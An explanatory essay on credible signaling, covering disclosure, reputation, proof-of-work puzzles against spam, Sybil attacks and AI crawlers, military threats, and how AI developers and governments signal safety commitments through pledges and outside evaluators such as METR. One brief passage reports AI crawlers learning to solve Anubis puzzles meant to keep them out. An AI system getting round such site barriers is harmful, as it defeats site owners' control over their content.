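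Another difficulty is that the audience may not agree on which type is "best". A company that proves it spends heavily on research may attract some investors and put off others. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives uncertainty about what the audience wants as a reason for companies not to disclose.

A buyer may also have time to take in only five of a salesman's twenty facts. For this case, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the five most favorable. The buyer correctly assumes that the other fifteen are no better than the worst of those five, but still doesn't know how favorable each one is.

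People are often less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average, so silence was a sensible response to trusting receivers.

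### Trust that a liar would lose

A receiver who can't fine a liar can still stop believing them. Suppose a lie gains the sender *g* today, while being believed is worth *v* at every later meeting. The sender values each meeting at only δ times the one before, either from impatience or because the relationship might end. If the receiver always discovers a lie and never trusts the liar again, honesty pays when

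*g* < δ*v* + δ²*v* + … = δ*v*/(1 − δ),

which is the same as δ > *g*/(*g* + *v*). If a lie gains 4 and trust is worth 1 per meeting, δ must be above 0.8. If the receiver discovers only half of all lies, the expected loss is halved and δ must be above about 0.89.

Losing trust is also a penalty, and it is easier to enforce than a fine. A receiver who ignores a known liar is usually just protecting itself, so it needs no extra incentive to punish. The penalty disappears if both sides know which meeting will be the last. The sender will lie at that meeting, so the receiver won't trust it there. The sender then has no trust to protect at the meeting before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first meeting.

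In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers a receiver who, unlike those discussed so far, is unsure what the sender wants. The sender may be a friend who shares the receiver's interests or an enemy with opposite ones, and the receiver can judge only by how reliable the sender has been. An enemy can therefore build trust by giving good advice and later exploit it with a lie.

Suppose the sender advises on three decisions worth 1, 2 and 10. An enemy gains the value of a decision if it misleads the receiver, and loses that value if it gives good advice. An enemy that lies at once gains 1, and then nobody believes it. An enemy that tells the truth twice and lies about the third decision gains 10 − 1 − 2, or 7. If 80 of 100 senders are friends and all the enemies wait in this way, the receiver learns nothing from two pieces of good advice. If half of the enemies had already lied, 80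 of the 90 senders with a clean record would be friends.

A receiver who controls the stakes can raise them slowly to discourage an enemy from waiting to lie. If each decision is worth less than twice the one before, a patient enemy does best to lie immediately, when the lie can do little harm. A friend loses nothing by giving good advice, while an enemy who gives it passes up a chance to do harm. A clean record can therefore be a costly signal, but it is convincing only if an enemy would have had to pass up enough harm to build it.

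Reputation may also keep signals honest between animals. Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000), in *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, modeled animals that meet repeatedly and found that honest, low-cost signals could evolve even if the animals had conflicting interests and gained nothing from coordinating. They also report that female rhesus macaques use honest, low-cost calls to ease their dealings with one another. If a female called peacefully and then attacked, others might flee from her next time. She would gain from one deception but lose future contact, like the lying sender in the formula. The macaques' calls fit this explanation, but honest calls between familiar animals don't alone show that fear of losing trust keeps them honest.

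### How the mechanisms compare

Differential cost and differential benefit depend on the signal being costly, so the receiver may never need to learn whether a particular sender told the truth. But most mechanisms in this section require someone to find out, either before the receiver acts on the claim or later.

| Mechanism | What the receiver must be able to observe | Who pays when it works | What breaks it |
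|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cost | The signal, and roughly what it costs each type | Honest senders, though the amount can be close to zero | A cheap way for the wrong type to produce the signal |
| Differential benefit | The signal, and roughly what each type gains from being believed | Honest senders, if the signal costs both types the same | A liar who gains as much as an honest sender |
| Penalties | Enough evidence to detect lies | Whoever checks, plus honest senders who are wrongly accused | Rare checks, liars with little to lose, or nobody willing to punish |
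| Lying costs | The claim, and how much senders usually exaggerate | Nearly all senders, through routine exaggeration | Cheap falsification, or a ceiling on claims |
| Checkable disclosure | Proof, and whether the sender has any to give | Nobody, if proof is free | Costly proof, senders who may not know, or trusting receivers |
| Reputation | The sender's identity and whether past claims were true | Honest senders, who give up the gains from lying | A known last meeting, a new name, or one very profitable lie |

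## Can computational work keep out spam and fake identities?

Reputation deters only senders who can't start again under a new name. Online, a new name is usually free, and so is sending another million emails. Proof of work makes both require computation, without charging money. It is evidence that a computer has done a set amount of computation, and it takes far more computation to produce than to check.

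In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed using computational work to deter junk email, after one of them returned from a short vacation to 241 messages. They didn't want a note to a friend to cost as much as a postage stamp, so they suggested that the sender's computer solve a moderately hard problem for each message. Solving many problems together must not take much less computation than solving them separately, or bulk mailers would do less work per message than other senders.

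One of their problems was to find a square root modulo a prime. For example, 6 is a square root of 13 modulo 23, because 6 × 6 is 36, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. If the prime is 1,024 bits long, finding an answer takes about a thousand multiplications, while checking it takes only one.

### Searching for zeros

Adam Back, who didn't know of this work, proposed a simpler puzzle in 1997 and described it more fully in *Hashcash* (2002). It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The sender combines the recipient's address and the date with a number, computes the hash, and tries other numbers until the hash begins with the required count of zeros. Cook (2018) explains in *What is proof-of-work?* that nobody can do much better than this trial and error if the hash function is good.

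Each bit of the hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a try produces *k* leading zeros with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ, and the sender needs 2ᵏ tries on average. For 20 zeros, that is 1,048,576 tries, which take about a second on a computer that makes a million tries a second. The receiver computes one hash, which takes a millionth of a second. Every extra zero doubles the sender's work without adding to the receiver's, so 30 zeros would take the same sender about 18 minutes.

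By chance, about one puzzle in seven takes more than twice the average time to solve. Back describes a remedy from Ari Juels and John Brainard: set several easier puzzles instead of one hard one. Sixteen puzzles with 16 zeros each take the same average work as one with 20 zeros, but the typical deviation falls from 100% of that average to 25%. The receiver then has to check 16 hashes instead of one.

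Including the address and date in the puzzle stops a sender from using one solution for many recipients, and the receiver keeps a list of solutions already used. An attacker could still spend a year preparing solutions for a single day. To prevent this, Back suggested adding something unpredictable to the puzzle, such as that week's winning lottery numbers.

### How hard the puzzle must be

A solution shows only that some computer did the work. It costs an honest sender and a spammer the same per message, so it can separate them only by differential benefit: the spammer earns very little from each email and has to send a great many. Suppose a spammer earns *p* per email and needs each machine to bring in *R* a day. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a puzzle that takes *T* seconds makes spamming unprofitable if

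*T* > 86,400 × *p*/*R*.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, estimated that a spammer's computer cost up to $1 a day to run and that spammers would want to make another $1 a day in profit from it.

| Earnings per email | What a machine must bring in per day | Emails needed | Puzzle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 cents | $1 (running costs) | 20,000 | 4.3 seconds |
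| 0.005 cents | $2 (running costs and pay) | 40,000 | 2.2 seconds |
| 0.1 cents | $2 (running costs and pay) | 2,000 | 43.2 seconds |

The lower price was barely profitable at the time. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to that level if puzzles made spam scarcer. With three sales per 100,000 emails, an advertiser would need to make $33 on each sale to afford that price, and mortgage leads were worth $50. They therefore settled on a puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds. This assumes spammers want to earn more than their running costs. A spammer content to cover those costs could continue until the puzzle took 86 seconds.

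The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton exempted. It would have spent 43 minutes a day on puzzles, mostly in the background.

But spammers also steal computing time by infecting other people's machines, whose owners then pay the running costs. Such a spammer is limited only by the number of machines and the hours in a day. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million infected machines. Keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each message would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve. A legitimate user's computer would then need almost six hours to send its 60 emails a day. Cutting spam to 0.1% would require nearly an hour of computation per email, too long for that computer to send 60 a day.

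Honest senders also differ in how much email they send, which an average doesn't show. Laurie and Clayton looked at a weekday's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Spammers' machines run around the clock, whereas many people switch on a computer shortly before sending, so the hourly rate matters most. By that measure, the 346-second puzzle would have held up 13% of legitimate senders. The 43-second puzzle would have held up 5%, after an allowance for spammers buying faster machines. A business that emails hundreds of customers looks much like a spammer if the receiver can observe only the work done per message.

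### A price that depends on the sender's record

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, replied that the puzzle need not be equally hard for everyone. In the simpler of their two schemes, a new sender must do 350 seconds of work per email. After 14 emails that no spam filter flags, the requirement drops to 10 seconds. One flagged email raises it back to 350 seconds for the next 14 emails.

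They assumed a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email. In their simulation, spammers worked for an average of about 349 seconds per email and honest senders for about 52. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for honest senders. They have an 87% chance (0.99¹⁴) of sending 14 emails without a false alarm, and 87% of 10 seconds plus 13% of 350 seconds is about 54 seconds.

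Linking the puzzle to reputation makes it a signal that takes more work for spammers than for honest senders. It also removes a weakness of ordinary reputation systems, because a spammer who takes a new name goes back to the hardest puzzle. Honest senders spend 52 seconds on average, which is no less than they would spend on a uniform puzzle hard enough to deter spammers who pay for their machines. The advantage is against spammers who use stolen machines, since a uniform puzzle hard enough to deter them would take everyone 346 seconds.

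The filter does most of the sorting, however, and a receiver with a filter that good could delete what it flags. The puzzle mainly makes mistakes less harmful, since a wrongly flagged sender does about 79 minutes of extra computing over the next 14 emails instead of losing a message. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed imposing puzzles only on suspected spam, which also depends on a filter. Dwork and Naor had already suggested exempting frequent correspondents and letting approved bulk mailers pay a fee for a mathematical shortcut.

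### One attacker with many names

Some systems depend on an accurate count of their separate participants. A network might store a file on five computers so that no single failure destroys it, but this doesn't protect the file from someone who controls all five. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur gave that name to one party creating many identities, and asked whether strangers on a network could prevent it by testing one another's resources.

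Suppose each newcomer must solve a puzzle that takes the slowest honest user's computer a minute, and an attacker's computer is 50 times as fast. If everyone has to solve a puzzle in the same minute, the attacker can maintain 50 identities. If the network instead tests newcomers whenever they arrive, the attacker can add 50 identities every minute, or 72,000 a day, because the computer is free again after each test.

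Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If ten vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, ten colluding attackers can vouch for as many false identities as they like. And if 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, even one attacker with the weakest computer can show a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 identities accepted.

Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to certify identities, a large network can't rule out Sybil attacks under realistic conditions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found certification to be the most commonly cited solution, but noted that Douceur offered no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate.

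### Counting computers, coins or people

Bitcoin's users have to agree on the order of payments without a central record keeper. If each account had a vote, whoever created the most accounts could decide the outcome. Bitcoin instead has computers compete to find a hash that meets a target, and the winner adds the next batch of payments to the record. Someone with 1% of the network's computing power wins about 1% of the time, however many names they use. According to Bitcoin Magazine, Hashcash's proof of work shaped research on digital money for more than a decade.

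The winner receives new coins only if others accept the batch. Someone who submits invalid payments therefore pays for the computing work without receiving the reward that would have covered its cost. Winning doesn't prove that a participant is honest, but this arrangement discourages cheating as long as no one controls most of the computing power.

The electricity used for proof of work can't be recovered. Competitors for a mining reward add machines until their costs use up most of it, so more efficient computers don't necessarily reduce total electricity use. *Proof of Work -> atmospheric carbon* (Laurie, 2009) quotes a message from January 2009, the month Bitcoin began, in which John Gilmore objected to deploying "a system designed to burn all available cycles". Requiring a puzzle for every email would also have used a lot of electricity. If 260 million computers each drew 120 watts for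 the six hours a day that the 346-second puzzle requires, they would use about 180 gigawatt-hours daily, roughly the output of seven or eight large power stations.

Proof of stake replaces computing power with money. Participants deposit coins and get influence in proportion to their deposits, so splitting the coins among many accounts gains them nothing. The deposit ties up their money, but they lose part of it only if they provably break the rules. Ethereum, another digital currency, switched to this system in 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99%.

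Neither system gives each person one vote, since anyone can buy more computers or coins. A personhood credential is meant to fix this. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one. Cryptography lets the holder prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are, and lets the site detect attempts to open a second account. This again requires Douceur's trusted authority, which might make mistakes or exclude people. Holders might also rent out their credentials, and a fake identity would then cost whatever they charge.

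### Puzzles for automated visitors

Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, uses proof of work to protect onion services, which are websites that people can reach only through Tor. Such a site can't block an attacker's address because it never sees one. Since 2023, a site under heavy load has been able to ask visitors for puzzle solutions and serve first those who did the most work. Back had suggested a similar scheme, in which puzzles appear only when a server is busy, but warned that it would favor people with fast processors. An attacker who can make the site seem busy may be able to make the puzzles harder for everyone else.

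Many websites now use computational puzzles to deter the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. Anubis, a program released in 2025, makes a visitor's browser find a hash with leading zeros before showing the page. Suppose the puzzle requires 16 leading zero bits, which takes 65,536 tries on average, and one solution gives access for a week.

| Visitor | Tries per second | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
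| Old phone | 10,000 | 6.6 seconds |
| Laptop | 100,000 | 0.7 seconds |
| Crawler's server | 10,000,000 | 0.007 seconds |

With these figures, the crawler could unlock 10,000 sites in about a minute. It could then copy thousands of pages from each, while a person with an old phone waits nearly seven seconds to read one page. The crawler spends less time on each puzzle and gains more from solving it, which is the reverse of what a credible signal needs. A separate puzzle for every page would make crawlers do more work the more pages they copy, but it would slow down readers too.

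Anubis can still stop crawlers that don't run the code in a page or that discard the record that they solved the puzzle. It therefore tests how a crawler's software works more than how much its owner will spend on computing, and programmers can change that software. Codeberg, a nonprofit that hosts software projects, reported in August 2025 that AI crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles.

### Faster and stolen computers

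If computing becomes cheaper for everyone, receivers can compensate by requiring more zeros. The puzzle fails when computing becomes cheaper only for attackers. Suppose a specialized chip makes an attacker's computing 100 times cheaper. To keep the attacker's cost the same, receivers would have to replace the 43-second email puzzle with one that takes an ordinary computer about 72 minutes per message. Older and smaller devices would take even longer. Laurie and Clayton noted that a puzzle taking 10 seconds on a fast desktop of the time could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a handheld organizer.

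Puzzles that depend on fetching data from memory narrow the gap between slow and fast machines, because memory speeds vary less than processor speeds. Laurie and Clayton cite a design with only a fourfold difference between the slowest and fastest machines. Such puzzles don't stop attackers from using stolen machines, which can be as good as anyone else's. Some researchers hoped that puzzles that can't be split into parts would hamper an attacker with many stolen machines, but Back replied that each machine could solve a separate puzzle.

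Dwork and Naor wanted a puzzle whose solution was useful for something else. Komargodski and Weinstein pursue this in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, replacing random hashing with matrix multiplication, a common kind of calculation. This would waste less computation, but it could make the puzzle a weaker deterrent to spam. Only costs that a spammer can't recover are a deterrent, and a spammer who could sell the result for what the calculation cost would recover all of them.

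### When a hard problem gets slightly easier

In 1992, Dwork and Naor noted that there was virtually no theory of moderately hard problems, so nobody could prove how much work a puzzle required. *Proofs of Useful Work* (Ball, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) based its puzzles on well-studied problems. These included finding whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero (3SUM) and finding the shortest route between every two of *n* points (all-pairs shortest paths). Researchers had long assumed that these took about *n*² and *n*³ steps, respectively. If so, no one could solve the puzzles much faster than expected.

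In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, using an algorithm that Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered. It takes about *n*^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and *n*^2.9995 for shortest paths. The security proofs for puzzles based on these problems therefore rest on false assumptions.

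The lower exponent makes little practical difference. For a million numbers, it cuts the steps for 3SUM by about 1%, and the algorithm's overhead could easily outweigh that. A faster 3SUM algorithm also doesn't necessarily help anyone solve the puzzles, because the security argument is only that a fast way to solve the puzzles would give a fast way to solve 3SUM. A slightly weaker assumption, such as that 3SUM takes at least *n*^1.99 steps, should restore most of the guarantee. Ball and colleagues also based puzzles on a third problem, Orthogonal Vectors, which the new algorithm doesn't speed up.

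*Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith, 2026) recommends basing such cryptography on assumptions whose failure would at least produce useful algorithms. These two assumptions met that standard, because the method that broke them also solves many other problems faster.

Hashcash and Bitcoin never relied on either assumption, and the new algorithm does not speed up the search for a hash with leading zeros. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* (2026) reports a different worry that discoveries made with AI could undermine the encryption tools that digital currencies use. Someone who broke the digital signatures that authorize payments, for example, could spend other people's coins, but the hash puzzles would be as hard as before.

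A shortcut for the hash function would matter more, especially if only one person knew it. Dwork and Naor thought a broken puzzle would do little harm in email, because anyone who sent enough messages to cause trouble would attract suspicion. In Bitcoin, a person whose secret shortcut saved enough work could outpace all the other computers and take control of the record before anyone replaced the puzzle.

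## How do governments and AI developers show that they mean what they say?

Governments and companies often need to show what they will do next. A solved puzzle can't show this, only that a computer did some work. A government that would never fight for a border province still wants its rivals to think it would, and a careless AI developer wants the public to think it is careful. Their words alone are cheap talk, so political scientists have studied what else could make a threat or a promise credible.

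### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to back up a threat. The leader can sink costs by spending money at once, for example to mobilize troops, or tie their own hands by creating a penalty for backing down later. Leaders typically do the latter by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning, a punishment political scientists call an audience cost.

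Suppose a rival is about to seize a border province but would rather withdraw than fight for it. A determined government values the province at 10 and a reluctant one values it at 4, and either would lose 7 in a war to keep it. The determined government would fight, because it would end up with 3. The reluctant one would end up with −3 if it fought, so it would give up the province and get 0.

Spending 5 on a mobilization can distinguish a determined government from a reluctant one. If the rival then withdraws, the determined government ends up with 5 instead of 3. The reluctant one would end up with −1, so it doesn't mobilize.

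Now suppose the government makes a public vow instead, and would lose 5 in support if it backed down. The reluctant government would now rather fight and get −3 than back down and get −5. Either type can make the vow, and the rival should withdraw in both cases. The vow works without revealing the government's type, because it changes what a reluctant government would do. The government also loses nothing by making the vow if the rival withdraws.

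Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. In the example, a rival that doubts the vow could end up at war with a government that would otherwise have given way. Leaders in Fearon's two models never bluff by sending a signal and then backing down when challenged. He noted that this logic does not hold in every real crisis, and left open the question of why.

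### Costs that come later and costs that come back

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more mechanisms by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterward.

| | Same cost whatever the sender does | Cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost, such as building a base abroad | Reducible cost, such as building bomb shelters |
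| **Paid later** | Installment cost, such as running the base | Tied hands, such as a public vow |

Installment costs can be large. Quek estimates that keeping about 20 American nuclear warheads at a base in a NATO country costs around $260 million a year. But a government might stop paying, so it may also need to tie its hands to make future payments credible.

Bomb shelters cost money immediately but make a war less damaging, so a government that builds them recovers some of their value if it carries out its threat. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of personnel at the American base at Guantanamo. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, shortly before the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed a settlement. Both steps would have made a war less damaging for the United States, though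 they would not have helped it win. Khrushchev also received other alarming reports, including one that American forces were on high alert, so nobody can isolate the effect of these steps.

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults recruited online. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. The threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Each participant saw one mechanism and one cost, then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

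| Type of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high cost made the threat significantly more credible than a free one, except when the side making the threat paid in installments. In that case, the difference could easily be due to chance. A low cost made the threat more credible only if the cost was reducible. Fearon had suspected that a small, half-hearted signal might itself suggest a lack of resolve.

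The rows are harder to compare with one another. Ratings of a free threat ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, although X paid nothing in any version, so the wording must have affected people's answers. In the versions with a cost of 10, a reducible cost and tied hands got almost identical ratings. They also gave X the same incentives. If Z stayed, X would have no net cost if it fought and would lose 10 if it didn't.

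The participants judged an imaginary country and had no decision to make. In earlier games Quek published in 2016, senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers backed down just as often without the signal as with it.

### Do audiences punish leaders who back down?

A public vow commits a leader only if breaking it would hurt the leader. Quek cites a 2012 study by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs, the political penalties for backing down from a public commitment, played a crucial role in any of them.

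Trachtenberg's finding is a serious problem for the claim that audience costs decide major crises, though they could still matter in smaller disputes. Historians may rarely see leaders punished because leaders who fear punishment avoid making vows they might break. The cost of deception in animal signals is hard to observe for the same reason. But Trachtenberg's finding doesn't depend on seeing punishment, because he looked at whether audience costs had mattered to the course of each crisis, and a threat of punishment could have mattered even if nobody carried it out.

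The threat of punishment by voters may be even weaker when a government makes a promise to a foreign rival, because voters might not mind if it broke that promise, especially if they benefited.

### Reading the intentions of AI developers

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In their scheme, a public commitment to test AI models ties a developer's hands, while a large investment in testing facilities is a sunk cost. Long-term tracking of the chips in data centers is an installment cost. Research on making models easier to interpret is a reducible cost, because it may bring benefits later.

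A signal can fit one of these labels without being credible. Even a careless developer might invest in testing facilities, because they would help it sell a better product. CSET defines costly signals as acts that leave the sender worse off if it fails to keep its word, which describes tied hands but not sunk or installment costs.

Imbrie and colleagues compared two signals from AI companies. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and the company's precautions. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. Imbrie and colleagues considered the delay the more successful signal of a commitment to safety, and classed it as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not recover. Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

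According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2026 interview that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but feared that releasing it would start an arms race. Claude came out in March 2023, and Amodei said that Anthropic lost its lead in consumer AI because of the delay. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that the world "probably" gained a few months.

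A careless developer would have had little reason to wait to release the model. It would have lost the same sales, and waiting would not have improved its reputation at the time because outsiders did not know about the model. This makes Anthropic's delay better evidence of sincerity than a public sacrifice. But outsiders largely have to take Anthropic's word for why it waited. The sacrifice may also have looked smaller in advance, because nobody yet knew how popular ChatGPT would be. A company can also choose which of its past sacrifices to publicize.

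### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a harder case, in which other governments fear that the United States will develop AI powerful enough to let it destroy their sovereignty. A rival such as China might then start a war to prevent this. The United States could reduce that danger by convincing its rivals that it would not use such an advantage against them.

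Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's models to this problem. Suppose each side would lose 4 in a preventive war. If the rival holds back, an aggressive United States later gains 20 by dominating it, while a restrained one would gain nothing from domination. If the rival believes the United States is restrained, a restrained United States gains 4 because it avoids the war. An aggressive one gains 24 because it also gets to dominate the rival.

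A sunk cost would have to be below 4 for the restrained type to pay it but above 24 to deter the aggressive type, so no sunk cost that is the same for both can work. In the dispute over the province, the same expense could separate the two types of government because being believed was worth 7 to the determined one and only 4 to the reluctant one. With reassurance, the liar gains more from being believed, so differential benefit makes honest signaling harder. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

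A penalty that the United States would incur only if it attacked could work, provided it was at least 20. Both types of government would accept it, because even an aggressive one would rather live in peace than face a preventive war. Neither would then attack, so neither would incur the penalty. The rival would not learn which type it faced, but it would no longer need to know. In this model, the promise not to attack is credible because breaking it would trigger the penalty.

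Finding such a penalty is difficult. A state that dominates the world may not care about its reputation, and a fortune by today's standards may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which new leaders or new ambitions make a government aggressive once the advantage is within reach. If the rival would lose 40 units by being dominated and 4 by going to war, it does better to attack if it sees more than a 10% chance of such a change. A large enough penalty would also restrain a government that turned aggressive later, so type shifts do the most damage to signals that show only what a government wants today.

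Patell and Guest propose several measures, from ordinary legislation to technology that doesn't yet exist.

| Measure | How it would restrain the United States | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow | AI systems would refuse to help with an attack | Training doesn't make AI systems follow rules reliably, and the government could retrain them |
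| Require the president to consult Congress before using force | Ignoring objections from Congress would be politically costly | A law that covers only combat lasting more than a week could miss a quick attack with AI-designed weapons |
| Keep AI chips in another country and use them remotely | The host could seize or destroy them after an attack | The chips might be worth too little, or the United States might take them back by force |
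| Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | The weapons could not strike first | Either side might deceive the sensors, and the United States might have other weapons |
| Shut down military data centers automatically after a first strike | An attack would immediately cost the attacker important assets | A false alarm could be disastrous, and new systems might lack the shutdown |

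A government's signals about AI can matter even though companies build the most advanced systems, because governments buy AI from companies and rivals may see the two as closely linked even if they aren't. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power. Restraint can also be defended against the charge that it makes concessions to adversaries, since the United States would itself benefit from avoiding war. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

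Their most important reply to the power shift problem is that a rival need not be completely reassured. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 40% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60% chance that the United States would then attack. The combined risk is 12%, above the 10% at which a preventive war becomes worthwhile. A signal that lowered the chance of an attack from 60% to 45% would cut the combined risk to 9%, enough to prevent the war. The advantage might also be temporary, in which case the promise would need to last only until the rival caught up.

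This reply is persuasive for rivals near the threshold, but it doesn't show that sunk costs make a signal credible. If both types would send the signal, it shouldn't change the rival's estimate at all. Patell and Guest concede that even a large penalty may fail if a rival is sure that the United States will gain the advantage and wants to use it. They also think the United States is very unlikely at present to accept the most demanding measures, which would limit its sovereignty.

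### What would a safety pledge cost an insincere developer?

Promises by AI companies are also reassurances. An insincere developer wants customers and regulators to trust it but would take serious risks to stay ahead of competitors. Under the two-type test, a pledge is a credible signal only if an insincere developer would lose more by copying a sincere one than it would gain from that trust.

Publishing a safety policy is a weak signal by this test. According to the technology firm NineTwoThree, Anthropic committed in its September 2023 policy to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. An insincere developer could have made the same promise at almost no immediate cost. The promise also had commercial value because it gave business customers something concrete to cite when comparing suppliers.

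Anthropic later weakened its safety pledge. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, quotes the new policy, under which Anthropic would delay dangerous AI "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This condition is harder to enforce because it depends on what Anthropic believes about its own lead. The change shows that the expected consequences of rewriting the promise were too small to hold the company to it. It doesn't show that the original promise was insincere, since a sincere developer might also have made the change if it thought that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful companies.

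Outside evaluators make deception harder. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified.

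METR published its first results under this arrangement on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

Some of the findings were awkward for Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in August the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, it called a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models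 Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

A developer with more damaging secrets has more to fear from such a review, so giving access is riskier for an insincere developer than for a sincere one. How much riskier depends on the chance of detection and the damage that would follow, as with the penalties for lying discussed earlier.

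METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers have to trust its judgment of evidence they can't see.

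In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic announced the terms, but Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority under them. An insincere developer could admit evaluators while it had little to hide and send them away later. Outsiders would notice and should then assume the worst, for the same reason that buyers are suspicious of an unlabeled box. But the developer would still escape further scrutiny, and suspicion would deter it only if customers or regulators acted on it.

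In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in mid-November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An insincere developer could ask for a delay to keep bad news quiet until after a product launch. Having four evaluators helps less if a problem falls outside the scope of all four.

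Promises of outside evaluation are also becoming common. Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. If every developer allows outside evaluation, doing so no longer distinguishes the careful developers, although the evaluators' findings still can.

### Agreements and proposed limits

On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. An insincere company could sign and then decide that testing was rarely appropriate, so it would give up very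 little by signing.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, perhaps because they expected signing to hurt them in some way, which would make signing a more credible signal. But they could have had other reasons, such as not wanting to endorse a French initiative. The promise to share alerts is more demanding than the promise to test, because a company that hid a serious incident would clearly have broken its promise to share alerts if the incident later came to light.

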